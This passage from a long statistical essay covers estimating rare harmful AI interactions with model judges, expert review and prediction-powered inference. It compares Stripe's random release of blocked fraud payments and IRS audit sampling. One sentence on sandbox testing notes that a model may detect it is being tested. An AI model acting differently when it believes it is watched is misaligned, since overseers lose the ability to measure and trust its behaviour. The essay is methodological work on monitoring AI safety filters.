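None of the sampling designs in the earlier sections would prevent this. If reviewers with the same error rates labelled the company's two-band sample, they would raise about eight false alarms in the low band. Each would count as 119 interactions, so the estimate would again average about 1,090. Weighting makes the sample represent the log as the reviewers would have labelled it, including their errors.

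If the company knew the false-positive rate exactly, the correction would give the right answer, 100. If it believed the rate was 0.09% instead of 0.1%, the correction would give 211, and if it believed 0.11%, the answer would be slightly below zero. To learn the rate with a standard error of 1 in 100,000, it would need n verified harmless interactions, where

√( 0.001 × 0.999 / n ) = 0.00001, so n ≈ 10,000,000.

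That is ten times as many interactions as the log contains. With 10,000 verified harmless interactions, the company would expect 10 false alarms, give or take 3. It would see 11 or more about 42% of the time, and the corrected estimate would then be negative.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, compare the number of human labels needed to measure a judge's errors with the number needed to estimate the rate directly from a random sample. For a rare behaviour, their formula reduces to roughly

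labels with the judge / labels without it ≈ f / ( p × (r − f)² ).

In our example this is about 12. The company could therefore get the precision of those ten million labels without the judge by having people label about 810,000 random interactions. Using the judge would save labels only if its false-positive rate were below about 8 in 100,000. The formula also overstates the judge's benefit, because it leaves out the work of finding enough harmful interactions to measure the judge's recall.

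Even when the behaviour is common, using a model as a judge often doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge each other's answers to difficult multiple-choice questions, which gave 56 pairs. The judge would have saved human labels in 6 pairs on one benchmark and in none on another. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but correcting for its mistakes would have taken four times as many labels as checking the answers directly. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been nearly as accurate.

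### Pinterest's rule for when to correct

Dobi and colleagues analysed the same problem for Pinterest's daily estimate. They write the relative error of the measured rate as approximately

f / p − (1 − r + f).

Poor recall can lower the estimated rate by at most 100%, but the relative error from false positives grows without limit as the true rate, p, gets smaller. With a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the estimate is too high whenever p is below about 1%. Pinterest therefore writes its prompts to minimise false positives, subject to a minimum recall.

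Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the estimated false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between the judge and human labellers approaches the smallest change the system is meant to detect. This default is sensible for rates well above the judge's error rate, because the correction adds noise.

The rule is less useful when the true rate is one in 10,000. The company could leave its figure uncorrected only if the judge's false-positive rate were below about 1 in 100,000. To show that, by the rule of three, it would need 300,000 verified harmless interactions with no false alarms. Otherwise it would have to apply the correction where it is least reliable. Tracking the uncorrected figure over time doesn't solve the problem either. If the true rate doubled, the measured rate would rise by only 8%,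 and an increase in the judge's false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.11% would look about the same.

Correcting the pass mark instead of the estimate doesn't remove the difficulty. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the formula for m to convert a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the judge's flag rate. For our judge, a failure limit of one in ten thousand becomes a limit of 1,090 flags per million interactions. The judge would flag 1,000 per million even if the model never did any harm, so the test depends on a difference of 90 flags per million.

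### Validating the judge on the right items

A judge's error rates must be measured on items like those it will label in use. If it makes more mistakes on widely seen content, a validation set that counts every item equally will misstate the error in a rate based on views. Pinterest has people label a random part of each day's sample, and weights their labels the same way as the rest. Dobi and colleagues put most of this human labelling into harmless items, because when violations are rare, most of the uncertainty in the corrected estimate comes from uncertainty about f.

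A judge with high recall can still have a high false-positive rate. *PROBE* (2026), a study of whether AI agents follow policies, compared a judge with two human annotators on 207 cases. The annotators found violations in 20% of cases and the judge in 77%. The judge missed only 4 of the 42 violations, a recall of about 90%, but wrongly flagged 121 of the other 165 cases. The annotators had disagreed on only one of the original 208 cases, so ambiguity in the policies can't explain so many false alarms.

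A judge's error rates measured on one model's answers may also be wrong for another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured judges by Youden's J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate (r − f), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's answers and 0.09 on Gemma 3's. When Fiedler used a single set of error rates for both models, the corrected comparison could confidently rank the worse model higher.

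Fiedler recommends checking J for each model before trusting a correction. That is good advice when the behaviour is common, but J barely changes with the errors that matter most for rare harms. Suppose the company releases a new model with the same true rate of harm but a writing style that raises the judge's false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.12%. J falls only from 0.899 to 0.8988. If the company corrects the new model's measured rate using the old error rates, it will conclude that harm has more than tripled.

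### Expert review of every flag

The practical remedy is to have experts review the interactions the judge flags before counting them as harmful. If experts check all 1,090 flagged interactions and keep only the 90 that are harmful, the judge's false alarms add reviewing time but no longer affect the estimate, so nobody needs to know the false-positive rate. The same method works on a sample, with each confirmed case keeping its sampling weight.

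The experts' own error rate still matters, specifically on flagged interactions that look harmful but are harmless. If they wrongly confirm 5% of the 1,000 false alarms, the number of confirmed cases rises from 90 to 140.

The main remaining problem is the 10 harmful interactions that the judge missed. The company can allow for them by dividing the confirmed count by the judge's recall, which it could estimate by running the judge on 100 known harmful interactions. If the judge catches 90, the Clopper–Pearson interval for its recall is 82% to 95%, so the estimated total is between 95 and 109.

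That range assumes that the known cases are as easy to catch as the unknown ones. This is doubtful, because someone or something has already caught the known cases. If the judge caught 90% of the known cases but only 45% of those in the log, the experts would confirm 45 and the company would estimate a total of 50, half the true total of 100.

Labelling a random sample of unflagged interactions avoids the assumption but has the same problem as sampling the low band. A sample of 10,000 from the 998,910 unflagged interactions would contain none of the 10 missed cases about 90% of the time. The company can still report the confirmed count as a minimum and give a separate upper limit for the number of cases the judge may have missed.

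### How rarity affects human labellers

So far we have assumed that the experts' recall is perfect. Experiments on visual search suggest that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

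Haste may explain part of this. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the effect almost disappeared when people could correct their previous answer, which suggests that they had often seen the target but had already pressed the wrong key. Such haste is less likely to explain the errors radiologists made in *If you don't find it often, you often don't find it*. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 without cancer to a breast-screening clinic's normal work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers, but only 12% of the same cancers in a session where half of the cases were positive.

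Rarity can also make people over-report a target rather than miss it. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari and colleagues showed people dots ranging from purple to blue. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call some of the purple ones blue. People also rejected more ambiguous research proposals as unethical ones became rarer. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021), Lyu, Levari and colleagues tried to reconcile the two effects. People who learned after each answer whether they were right tended to miss rare targets, while people who got no feedback tended to see too many.

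Reading conversations is more like judging research proposals than searching luggage, and labellers seldom learn whether they were right. Over-flagging therefore seems at least as likely as missing cases, and it distorts the estimate more. If labellers wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless interactions, a uniform sample of 10,000 with one true case will also produce about ten false alarms. A team should measure both kinds of error on its own material.

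### Seeded cases, blind mixing and repeat labels

Analysts usually measure labellers' recall by seeding the queue with interactions whose correct label is already known. The labellers don't know which ones are seeded, and the analyst removes them before calculating the rate of harmful interactions. If labellers catch 80 of 100 seeded harmful cases, their recall on cases of that kind is about 80%. But adding 100 harmful cases to a queue of 10,000 raises their share from 0.01% to about 1%, so recall may look better than it is in ordinary work. The mammogram study avoided this problem by spreading its cases over nine months.

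Labellers also shouldn't see the judge's verdict, the risk score or the band an item came from, because they might defer to it. The company could mix the 1,090 flagged interactions with 1,090 random unflagged ones. About 4% of this queue would be harmful, so labellers would also see harmful cases often enough to stay in practice.

Labelling each item more than once reduces the effect of individual mistakes. In two policy areas at Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues compared the majority vote of three professional reviewers with the decision of one, treating expert labels as correct. Voting raised recall by 3.3 and 2.8 percentage points and lowered the false-positive rate by 1.9 and 1.3 points. A single reviewer in the first area must therefore have wrongly flagged at least 1.9% of the harmless items, which is 19 times the rate we assumed for the judge. The test items were probably harder than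 ordinary traffic, so the rate in daily use may be much lower, but we can't assume that it is.

Taking the majority vote of three reviewers helps most when their mistakes are independent. If each reviewer had a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging any harmless interaction, a majority would do so only about three times in a million. But reviewers tend to mislabel the same ambiguous items, and voting doesn't settle what the rule means. Getting a second opinion only on positive labels takes less work than repeating every label and removes many false alarms, but it can't recover a case that the first reviewer missed.

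Most false positives at Pinterest are borderline content, according to Dobi and colleagues. If one interaction in a thousand is borderline, the AI company's log contains 1,000 of them, ten times the number of clearly harmful ones. The measured rate of harm then depends mainly on how reviewers label the borderline cases. It seems best for experts to decide in writing how to label each recurring kind, and for earlier items to be relabelled to match. If some cases remain disputed, the company can report the rate with and without them.

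### Prediction-powered inference

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced *prediction-powered inference* in 2023 as a way to combine many cheap labels with a few expert ones. The judge labels everything, experts label a random subset of m items, and the subset shows how far the judge is off on average. Let Jᵢ be the judge's label for item i and Yᵢ the expert's, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The estimate is

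p̂ = (judge's rate on all items) − (1/m) × Σ (Jᵢ − Yᵢ),

where the sum runs over the expert-labelled subset. If the judge flags too much, the average difference is positive and the formula subtracts it. The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, provided the experts are right and the subset is random. Unlike Rogan and Gladen's correction, the method doesn't require separate estimates of recall and the false-positive rate.

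It has become popular for evaluating language models. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, used it to estimate how often people prefer one chatbot's answer to another's, and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses it to watch for deterioration in models already in use. Chen and colleagues also tested a refined version called PPI++, which multiplies the judge's contribution by a factor λ, so that a poor judge counts for less:

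p̂ = (experts' rate in the subset) + λ × (judge's rate on the other items − judge's rate in the subset).

In their chatbot comparisons, users' votes served as the expert labels and covered 10% of the data. PPI++ gave 90% intervals that were 27 to 30 percentage points wide, compared with 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. However, their simulations only covered true rates between 10% and 90%.

The table applies their variance formulas to our example, with expert labels on 10,000 random interactions and judge labels on the rest. It gives the standard error as a share of the true rate, for the judge we have been using and for one with a hundredth of its false-positive rate. Both have 90% recall.

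| Method | False-positive rate 0.1% | False-positive rate 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels only | 100% | 100% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 355% | 50% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 319% | 46% |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 96% | 45% |

With the first judge, the original method is about three times less precise than ignoring the judge, because the estimate depends on how many of the judge's false alarms happen to be in the subset. PPI++ avoids this by setting λ to about 0.08, roughly the share of flagged interactions that are really harmful, but it reduces the number of labels needed by only about 7%. The second judge would more than halve the standard error, so reducing false alarms helps far more than choosing a better formula.

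The formulas assume large samples, and the method fails when the subset contains no harmful interactions, which happens to our company 37% of the time. PPI++ estimates λ from how often the judge and the experts flag the same items. If the experts flag nothing, λ is zero, and so are the estimate and its standard error, as with the usual formula.

With a smaller subset, the original version can fail in the other direction. If experts label only 1,000 interactions, there is a 36% chance that they agree with the judge on every one. The correction is then zero, and the company reports the judge's raw figure of about 1,090 per million, with a 95% interval of roughly 1,025 to 1,155, when the true rate is 100 per million.

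Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, observed a milder form of the problem in credit-card data, where 223 of 142,404 payments were fraudulent. They expected 5.6 frauds among the 2.5% of payments that were labelled. Nominal 95% intervals from prediction-powered inference contained the true rate 92.1% of the time, the same as intervals from uniform sampling without predictions. At a rate of one in ten thousand, the company would need about 56,000 labels to expect as many cases.

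A random subset is also a poor use of expert time, since 10,000 random interactions would include only about 11 of the 1,090 that the judge flagged. The company would learn more if experts reviewed every flagged interaction and a sample of the rest.

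## When a safeguard hides the outcomes: card fraud at Stripe

A safeguard that blocks suspicious cases also prevents the outcomes that reviewers need to label. Stripe, which processes card payments for online businesses, has this problem with its fraud filter, Radar. When Radar lets through a payment made with a stolen card, the cardholder usually notices the charge and disputes it, but when Radar blocks a payment, nobody learns whether it was fraud.

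Researchers call this the problem of *selective labels*. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant reoffends only if a judge releases them before trial. The cases with known outcomes are not a random sample, so error rates calculated from them alone can be badly wrong.

### A retrained model that looked much worse

Michael Manapat, then a manager at Stripe, described the consequences in a 2018 conference talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*. By his account, Stripe trained a fraud model at the end of 2013, tested it on October's payments, and began blocking every payment with a risk score above 50. A year later, it trained and tested a new model with the same features and algorithm. The new model looked much worse in testing and also did badly in use.

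Manapat did not think changes in fraudsters' methods could explain so large a drop. For a year, the first model had removed the fraud it recognised from the data, so the second had few examples of that fraud to learn from. Leela Senthil Nathan, also of Stripe, warned in *Train, Evaluate, Repeat* (2018) that models trained this way would "forget" how to detect it. The fraud left in the test data was also mostly fraud that the first model had missed, so part of the drop probably came from a harder test.

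Stripe's remedy was to let through, at random, a few payments it would otherwise have blocked, and it still appears to do something similar. *Transaction risk prevention*, part of Stripe's current documentation, says the company changes the reported risk score for "a small subset of payments" to measure recall and the false-positive rate and to collect data for new models. Scores now run from 0 to 99, and Radar blocks payments at 75 or above by default. Stripe's *Optimizing payments at scale* also says that Radar blocks fewer than 0.05% of legitimate payments, a figure that requires an estimate of how many blocked payments were legitimate. The documentation doesn't explain how Stripe chooses the payments whose scores it changes, so the details that follow are evidence only of its past practice.

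### Letting one blocked payment in twenty through

In the simplest version, the system gives each payment it would otherwise block a 5% chance of going ahead. Each payment let through this way counts as 1/0.05 = 20 payments, by the usual inverse-probability weighting. Manapat's example has 1,000,000 payments, of which 100,000 score above 50.

| | Score below 50 | Score above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| All payments | 900,000 | 100,000 |
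| Payments that went ahead | 900,000 | 5,000 |
| Of these, legitimate | 890,000 | 1,000 |
| Of these, fraudulent | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Weight of each | 1 | 20 |
| Estimated frauds | 10,000 | 80,000 |

Precision needs no weights, because 4,000 of the 5,000 released payments were fraudulent, or 80%. For recall, the analyst compares the estimated fraud above the blocking score with all fraud:

recall = (4,000 / 0.05) / (4,000 / 0.05 + 10,000) = 80,000 / 90,000 ≈ 0.89.

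The standard error of this estimate is only about 0.15 percentage points. Without the weights, the company would count 4,000 of 14,000 frauds as caught, a recall of 29%.

Stripe could avoid releasing any blocked payments by assuming that all of them were fraudulent. In this example, the estimated recall would be 91%, which is nearly right, but the estimated precision would be 100%, and Stripe would never discover that it was turning away 20,000 legitimate payments. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) points out that models trained on such labels learn from earlier models' false alarms. Stripe instead gave each released payment a weight of 20 in both training and testing.

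Manapat's figures are invented and imply that 9% of payments are fraudulent. Stripe's *How we built it* puts the real rate at around one in 1,000. At that rate and with the same recall, Stripe would block about 890 frauds in a million payments, and a 5% release would let 44 of them through. The standard error of the recall would rise to about 1.4 percentage points, still small enough for most purposes.

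Manapat recommends making one random release decision for the whole checkout session. A fraudster may try the same card ten times in a row, and if the system drew a new random number each time, at least one attempt would get through 40% of the time. A single decision per session also keeps the units in the analysis roughly independent, as the formulas require.

### A release chance that falls with the score

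Releasing a flat 5% of the payments that would be blocked lets through many that are almost certainly fraudulent. Manapat preferred to release many payments just above the threshold, where the model's predictions are least certain, and perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 at a score of 100. The system records each payment's score, its chance of release and the decision. Manapat's slides show six payments from such a log.

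| Payment | Score | Chance of passing | Decision | Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | Allow | Legitimate | 1 |
| 2 | 45 | 1 | Allow | Fraud | 1 |
| 3 | 55 | 0.30 | Block | Unknown | – |
| 4 | 65 | 0.20 | Release | Fraud | 5 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.0005 | Block | Unknown | – |
| 6 | 60 | 0.25 | Release | Legitimate | 4 |

The analyst drops payments 3 and 5 and adds up the weights of the rest. Payments 4 and 6 scored above 50 and have a total weight of 9, of which 5 is fraud, so the precision is 5/9, or 56%. The two frauds, payments 2 and 4, have a total weight of 6, so the recall is 5/6, or 83%.

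The company can also use the same log to test rules it has never used. Blocking only payments scoring above 62 would raise precision to 100% and leave recall at 83%, while blocking those above 40 would give 60% precision and 100% recall. The company can also rescore the old payments with new models, which lets it compare any number of candidates without running a live experiment for each.

Manapat suggests using the bootstrap for error bars, which means recalculating precision and recall on perhaps 1,000 resamples of the log's rows, drawn with replacement. Four rows are far too few for this. About a third of the resamples would leave out payment 4, making recall zero or undefined, and in the rest recall could be anywhere from 63% to 100%.

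Millions of rows help, but a few very large weights can dominate the result. A payment with a one-in-10,000 chance of passing counts as 10,000 payments if it gets through. When Stripe first plotted its precision and recall over a rolling 90-day window, the lines jumped. Manapat traced the jumps to single high-scoring payments entering or leaving the window.

A steep curve can also make the estimate of recall much less precise. Suppose half of the 80,000 blocked frauds score just above the threshold and half score near 100. Releasing 9.9% of the first half and 0.1% of the second lets 4,000 frauds through, the same number as a flat 5% release rate would. But the standard error of the estimated number of blocked frauds rises from about 1,200 to about 6,350.

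Post-stratification by score removes most of this error, because the company knows how many payments it blocked in each score band. If 99% of the payments in the top band are fraudulent, the error with the steep curve falls to about 720, compared with about 510 for the flat rate. But the steep curve releases nearly twice as many legitimate payments, so the company learns more about the customers it wrongly turns away.

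### What the deliberate losses buy

Every released fraud costs somebody money. Manapat treats this loss as a measurement budget and imagines a risk team that agrees to lose $10,000 a month. With a low, flat release rate, the relative standard error of the estimated number of blocked frauds is about 1/√k, where k is the number of frauds released. If the average fraud costs $100, the budget covers 100 released frauds, which gives an error of about 10%. Halving the error would cost $40,000 a month. At a recall of 0.89, a 10% error in the number of blocked frauds changes the recall by about one percentage point, so the smaller budget seems sufficient.

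It is less clear who should pay when a changed score lets a fraudulent payment through. Stripe holds businesses responsible for the payments they accept, but its documentation doesn't explain who covers the loss in this case.

A company can avoid these losses by guessing the outcomes of blocked cases from those of accepted ones, which lenders call reject inference. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) cites a 2004 study by Crook and Banasik, who found that the assumption this method needs holds only under narrow conditions. The guesses can still help improve a filter. *SR-Fraud* (2026) reports that in a test with historical payments, inferred labels raised recall by 12.3 percentage points over a fixed model, and true labels raised it by 15.0. But it cautions that the inferred labels don't show whether any particular blocked payment was fraudulent, so they are a poor substitute for random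 release when the aim is to measure recall.

### Disputes that arrive weeks later

Even a released payment gets its label late. Manapat allowed about 60 days for disputes to come in before using a month's payments for testing. In *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022) measured how long a real detection system took to block a card after the first fraud on it. The system blocked only 1% of the defrauded cards within an hour and 30% within a day. Most of the rest took up to a week or ten days, and cardholders sometimes reported frauds weeks after the payment.

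Late disputes can distort precision and total fraud while leaving recall unchanged. Suppose only half of the disputes have arrived in Manapat's example. The company would see 2,000 frauds among the released payments and 5,000 among those that scored below 50. Its estimated recall would still be 40,000 / 45,000, or 0.89, because both counts are halved. But its estimated precision would be 40% instead of 80%, and its estimate of total fraud would be half the true number. If cardholders noticed blatant frauds sooner than subtle ones, estimated recall would also be too high, because disputes over the released payments would arrive first.

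Waiting for the missing disputes solves this, but by then the estimate describes an earlier period. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the wait a "blind period" and notes that fraudsters exploit it by changing their methods while keeping their payments statistically similar to legitimate ones.

Deng (2026) proves in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* that random audits with delayed labels cannot guarantee today's error rate unless the analyst also assumes a limit on how fast that rate can change. The records so far could be identical whether the automated decisions still waiting for labels are all correct or all wrong, so no calculation based on those records can distinguish the two cases.

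Deng also simulated random audits on two days of European card payments. With 10% of payments audited and no delay, there was enough evidence to certify an automated decision rule 25.4% of the time. With a seven-hour delay, this fell to 2.9%. A seven-hour delay matters here only because the data cover two days, but the same trade-off applies to weeks of delay in a system that changes every few months.

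### Labels only for investigated alerts

Most payments that go ahead never get a label from an investigator. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2017), by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes a system in which investigators phone the holders of the few cards with the riskiest payments. Cardholders report some of the other frauds themselves. After a waiting period, such as a month, the system labels every remaining payment as genuine. Frauds that nobody notices therefore stay labelled as genuine, which makes the estimated recall too high.

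The investigators' labels arrive quickly, but they cover only payments that the model had already flagged. The share of fraud among those payments measures the precision of the alerts, but not how much fraud the model missed. Retraining on these labels alone also repeats the mistake in Manapat's story, because the new model is trained only on the kinds of payment that the old one flagged.

Checking random payments would remove the bias but find very few frauds. Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018), in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, worked with 12 million payments, of which about 0.2% were fraudulent, and assumed that investigators could check 100 alerts a day. They considered reserving some of the checks for exploration, but argued that choosing them all at random would be impractical in a working system. At that fraud rate, ten random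 checks a day would find about one fraud every 50 days.

Random audits add review work, but they can also reduce the total. In Deng's simulations on online purchases, people had to review 27.0% of payments when the audit rate was 5%, because there was too little evidence to automate more decisions. The total fell to 23.2% at an audit rate of 10%, then rose to 37.6% at 30% because the audits took up so much reviewer time.

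### Blocked requests that are too dangerous to release

Suppose the AI company's filter blocks 300 harmful interactions and misses 100, so its recall is 75%. Releasing a random 5% of what the filter blocks would send about 15 harmful answers to users. The estimate of how many harmful interactions the filter blocked would still have a standard error of about 25%, and reducing that to 10% would require sending users about 75 harmful answers.

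Releasing a random share of blocked outputs seems defensible when the harm is small and reversible, as with a rude reply. For catastrophic behaviour it is unacceptable however small the share, because an AI company can't take back working instructions for a biological weapon the way a bank can refund a stolen $100. The company therefore has to observe what the model would have done without letting it happen.

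If the filter blocks answers after the model has written them, experts can review a random sample or all of them. They don't have to wait for a dispute, and a larger sample takes more reviewing time but puts no user at risk. But they can't see what would have happened next, so they have to judge whether the instructions would have worked, whether the user would have acted on them, and what the user would have asked afterwards.

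Doctors face a similar difficulty when a treatment decision prevents anyone from learning whether a patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' guesses about the unknown outcomes and evaluates these patients separately from those whose outcomes are known. The AI company could similarly report how many withheld answers contained dangerous content and, separately, experts' guesses about what harm those answers would have caused.

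If the filter stopped the request before the model answered, there is no answer to review. The company can instead run the request in a sandbox, where the output reaches no user and the tools are simulated. It can run the request many times to see how likely a harmful answer is.

A sandbox has the same weaknesses as OpenAI's deployment simulation. It differs from the live product, especially for agents, and the model may detect that it is being tested. A sandbox also can't reproduce the user. After a refusal, the user may rephrase the request or give up, so the rest of the real conversation doesn't show how they would have responded to an answer.

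Neither method finds the 100 harmful interactions that the filter missed. Stripe learns about most missed frauds because cardholders dispute the charges, but it has to take risks to learn about the payments it blocked. The AI company can fairly safely study what it blocked, but a user who wanted a dangerous answer and got one has no reason to report it. The precision of the company's recall estimate therefore depends mainly on how well it samples the interactions that the filter allowed.

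## Finding cases while estimating the total: US tax audits

A random sample is good for measuring a rate but poor for finding cases, since most of its items are harmless. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has to do both, because it estimates how much tax goes unpaid and tries to recover as much of it as it can. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes the IRS's two audit programmes. The National Research Program has traditionally audited a stratified random sample of about 15,000 individual tax returns a year to estimate total unpaid tax. Operational audits target returns that probably understate the tax due. The IRS also uses the random audits to train the formula that scores returns for operational audits.

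### Why targeted audits give no total

The IRS doesn't use operational audits to estimate how much individuals underreport their income. The main difficulty is that the returns have no known inclusion probabilities. A high score makes an audit more likely, but the IRS also considers other policy aims, and a return with a low score may have almost no chance of selection. Operational audits also cover specific issues and may miss other errors, while a random audit checks nearly every line of a return. The IRS does use operational audits in other parts of the tax gap estimate, according to the blog Don't Mess With Taxes.

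Even the random sample needs weights, because it deliberately overrepresents high earners and business owners. In the 2014 sample, auditors found an average of $5,024 in unreported tax per return. Weighting each return by the number of returns it represents lowers the average to $1,218. Across 143 million returns, the weighted average gives a total of $174 billion in unreported tax, instead of $718 billion.

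Critics object that random audits burden people who have done nothing wrong. Between 2006 and 2014, 47% to 56% of these audits changed the tax due by less than $200. The National Taxpayer Advocate's *2026 Purple Book* (2025), a list of proposals to Congress from an independent office within the IRS, recommends compensating people whose random audit finds nothing to change.

### A smaller sample and an ageing estimate

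The programme's sample shrank from 45,000 returns for tax year 2001 to about 14,200 for 2015 and 4,000 for 2021, according to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress. IRS officials expected it to stay at 4,000. Only 1,500 of the 4,000 are a random sample of the whole population, which the IRS now stratifies partly by how much a return might reveal about new kinds of underreporting. The IRS uses a model to pick the other 2,500 for their high expected tax change. With everything else equal, cutting a random sample from 14,200 to 1,500 roughly triples the standard error. The IRS publishes no standard errors for its tax gap estimate, so readers can't see this effect.

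Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* puts the latest gross gap, for tax year 2022, at $696 billion, of which the IRS will eventually collect about $90 billion, leaving $606 billion. The projection relies on audits from 2014 to 2016, when the gross gap averaged $496 billion a year. It generally assumes that people are as honest as they were then, so we can infer little from the increase about whether compliance has changed. The IRS was due to publish an update in autumn 2025 but had not done so by mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*.

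Future estimates may also have gaps. The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026) reports that the division for small businesses and the self-employed started no new audits from March to September 2025. Examiners from that division also carry out the random audits, so the pause may have affected those too.

The auditors' recall is another large source of uncertainty. They found an average of $145 billion a year in underreported individual income tax for 2014 to 2016, and the IRS raised this to $278 billion to allow for what they missed. The IRS therefore assumes that a nearly line-by-line audit finds only about half of the missing money. The share may be even lower for the very rich. GAO reports that when the IRS had specialists in wealthy taxpayers review returns with incomes above $30 million, they generally flagged different issues from the usual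 examiners.

### One sample for both aims

Henderson and colleagues, some of whom work at the IRS, tested whether a single sample could both recover money and estimate the total. They used the random audits from 2006 to 2014 and treated each year's sample as if it were the whole population. They therefore had the audit result for every return, but revealed it only when a strategy selected that return.

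Each strategy could select 600 returns a year for audit from more than 10,000. Each return had about 500 variables, including every figure the taxpayer had reported. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, predicted how much extra tax an audit would find. Audit results arrived a year late, so the choices for 2008 could use only results from 2006, and the first two years' audits were entirely random. The team repeated the experiment 20 times, each time with a different random 80% of the returns.

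The simplest strategy is to audit the 600 returns with the highest predictions. One variant replaces about 10% of these with random picks. Another adds a bonus for returns on which the trees disagree, in the hope of learning more from them. For these strategies, the team estimated the total by adding up the model's predictions for all returns. The estimate therefore depends on how well a model trained mostly on suspicious-looking returns predicts the returns that nobody audited.

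### Adaptive Bin Sampling

The team's own strategy, Adaptive Bin Sampling (ABS), keeps the inclusion probabilities known. It first predicts the extra tax for every return. In the two settings the team highlights, it then audits the 480 returns with the highest predictions (80% of the budget) and chooses the other 120 at random.

To choose those 120, ABS transforms the remaining predictions with a formula such as exp(α × prediction). A small α makes the transformed scores nearly equal, which helps the estimate. Increasing α favours returns with high predictions, which brings in more money. ABS then groups returns with similar scores into bands of at least 120, so that no band can run out of returns.

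For each of the 120 audits, ABS draws a band with a probability proportional to the band's average transformed score, and then picks a return from that band uniformly at random. If there are m random audits, and band h has Nₕ returns and a chance πₕ per draw, each return in it has an inclusion probability of

p = m × πₕ / Nₕ.

The final step counts each audited return as 1/p returns. An invented population of 10,000 shows how different these weights can be.

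| Group | Returns | Average transformed score | Chance per draw | Expected audits | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions | 480 | – | – | 480 | 1 |
| High band | 120 | 0.6 | 60% | 72 | 1.7 |
| Middle band | 1,400 | 0.3 | 30% | 36 | 39 |
| Low band | 8,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 12 | 667 |

The 480 returns with the highest predictions have an inclusion probability of 1, so each has a weight of 1, representing only itself and adding no sampling error. The estimate for the other 9,520 relies entirely on 120 random audits, and every $1,000 of unpaid tax those audits find in the low band adds $667,000 to the estimated total.

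An optional setting gives each band a minimum chance of being picked on each draw, which limits the largest weights. ABS keeps the bands and their chances fixed until the year's audits are complete. Methods that choose each item based on the previous result need a different correction.

### Revenue, bias and spread

The table gives the results. Revenue is the extra tax found over all nine years. Bias and spread (the standard deviation of the estimates) are percentages of the true average, and total error combines the two.

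| Strategy | Revenue | Bias | Spread | Total error | Audits with no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 21.5% | 36.5% |
| Bonus for uncertainty | $42.4m | 15.3% | 9.4% | 20.9% | 38.6% |
| 10% random, estimate from the model | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 10.5% | 38.3% |
| 10% random, estimate from those audits only | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 40.8% | 38.3% |
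| ABS, more weight on revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 34.2% | 37.6% |
| ABS, more weight on the estimate | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 26.8% | 38.3% |
| All random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 13.1% | 53.1% |

(The last row contains an error somewhere, since the total error can't be smaller than the spread.)

Making a tenth of the picks random cut the bias of the model's estimate from 16.4% to 6.1%. Revenue was 5% lower, but that could be due to chance. The bonus for uncertainty led to more audits of high earners, whose returns are hard to predict, without raising more revenue. The model may be uncertain about these returns because it has seen few of them or because they vary widely, and more audits help only with the first problem.

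The unbiased estimates were usually further from the truth than the model's. ABS had a total error of 27% or 34%, while the model's estimate with 10% random picks had 10.5%. Henderson and colleagues still consider estimates that aren't guaranteed to be unbiased unacceptable for much public policy. That seems right for a published total, because the IRS couldn't measure the bias. The researchers could measure it only because they already had the result for every return.

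The measured biases of 0.4% and 0.6% are weak evidence that ABS is unbiased. With a spread of 25% to 31% and only 20 repetitions, the average error is uncertain by two or three percentage points. The same uncertainty can explain the 4.3% bias measured for the estimate from random picks alone, which is also unbiased in theory. The reason to trust ABS is the proof that its weights are correct.

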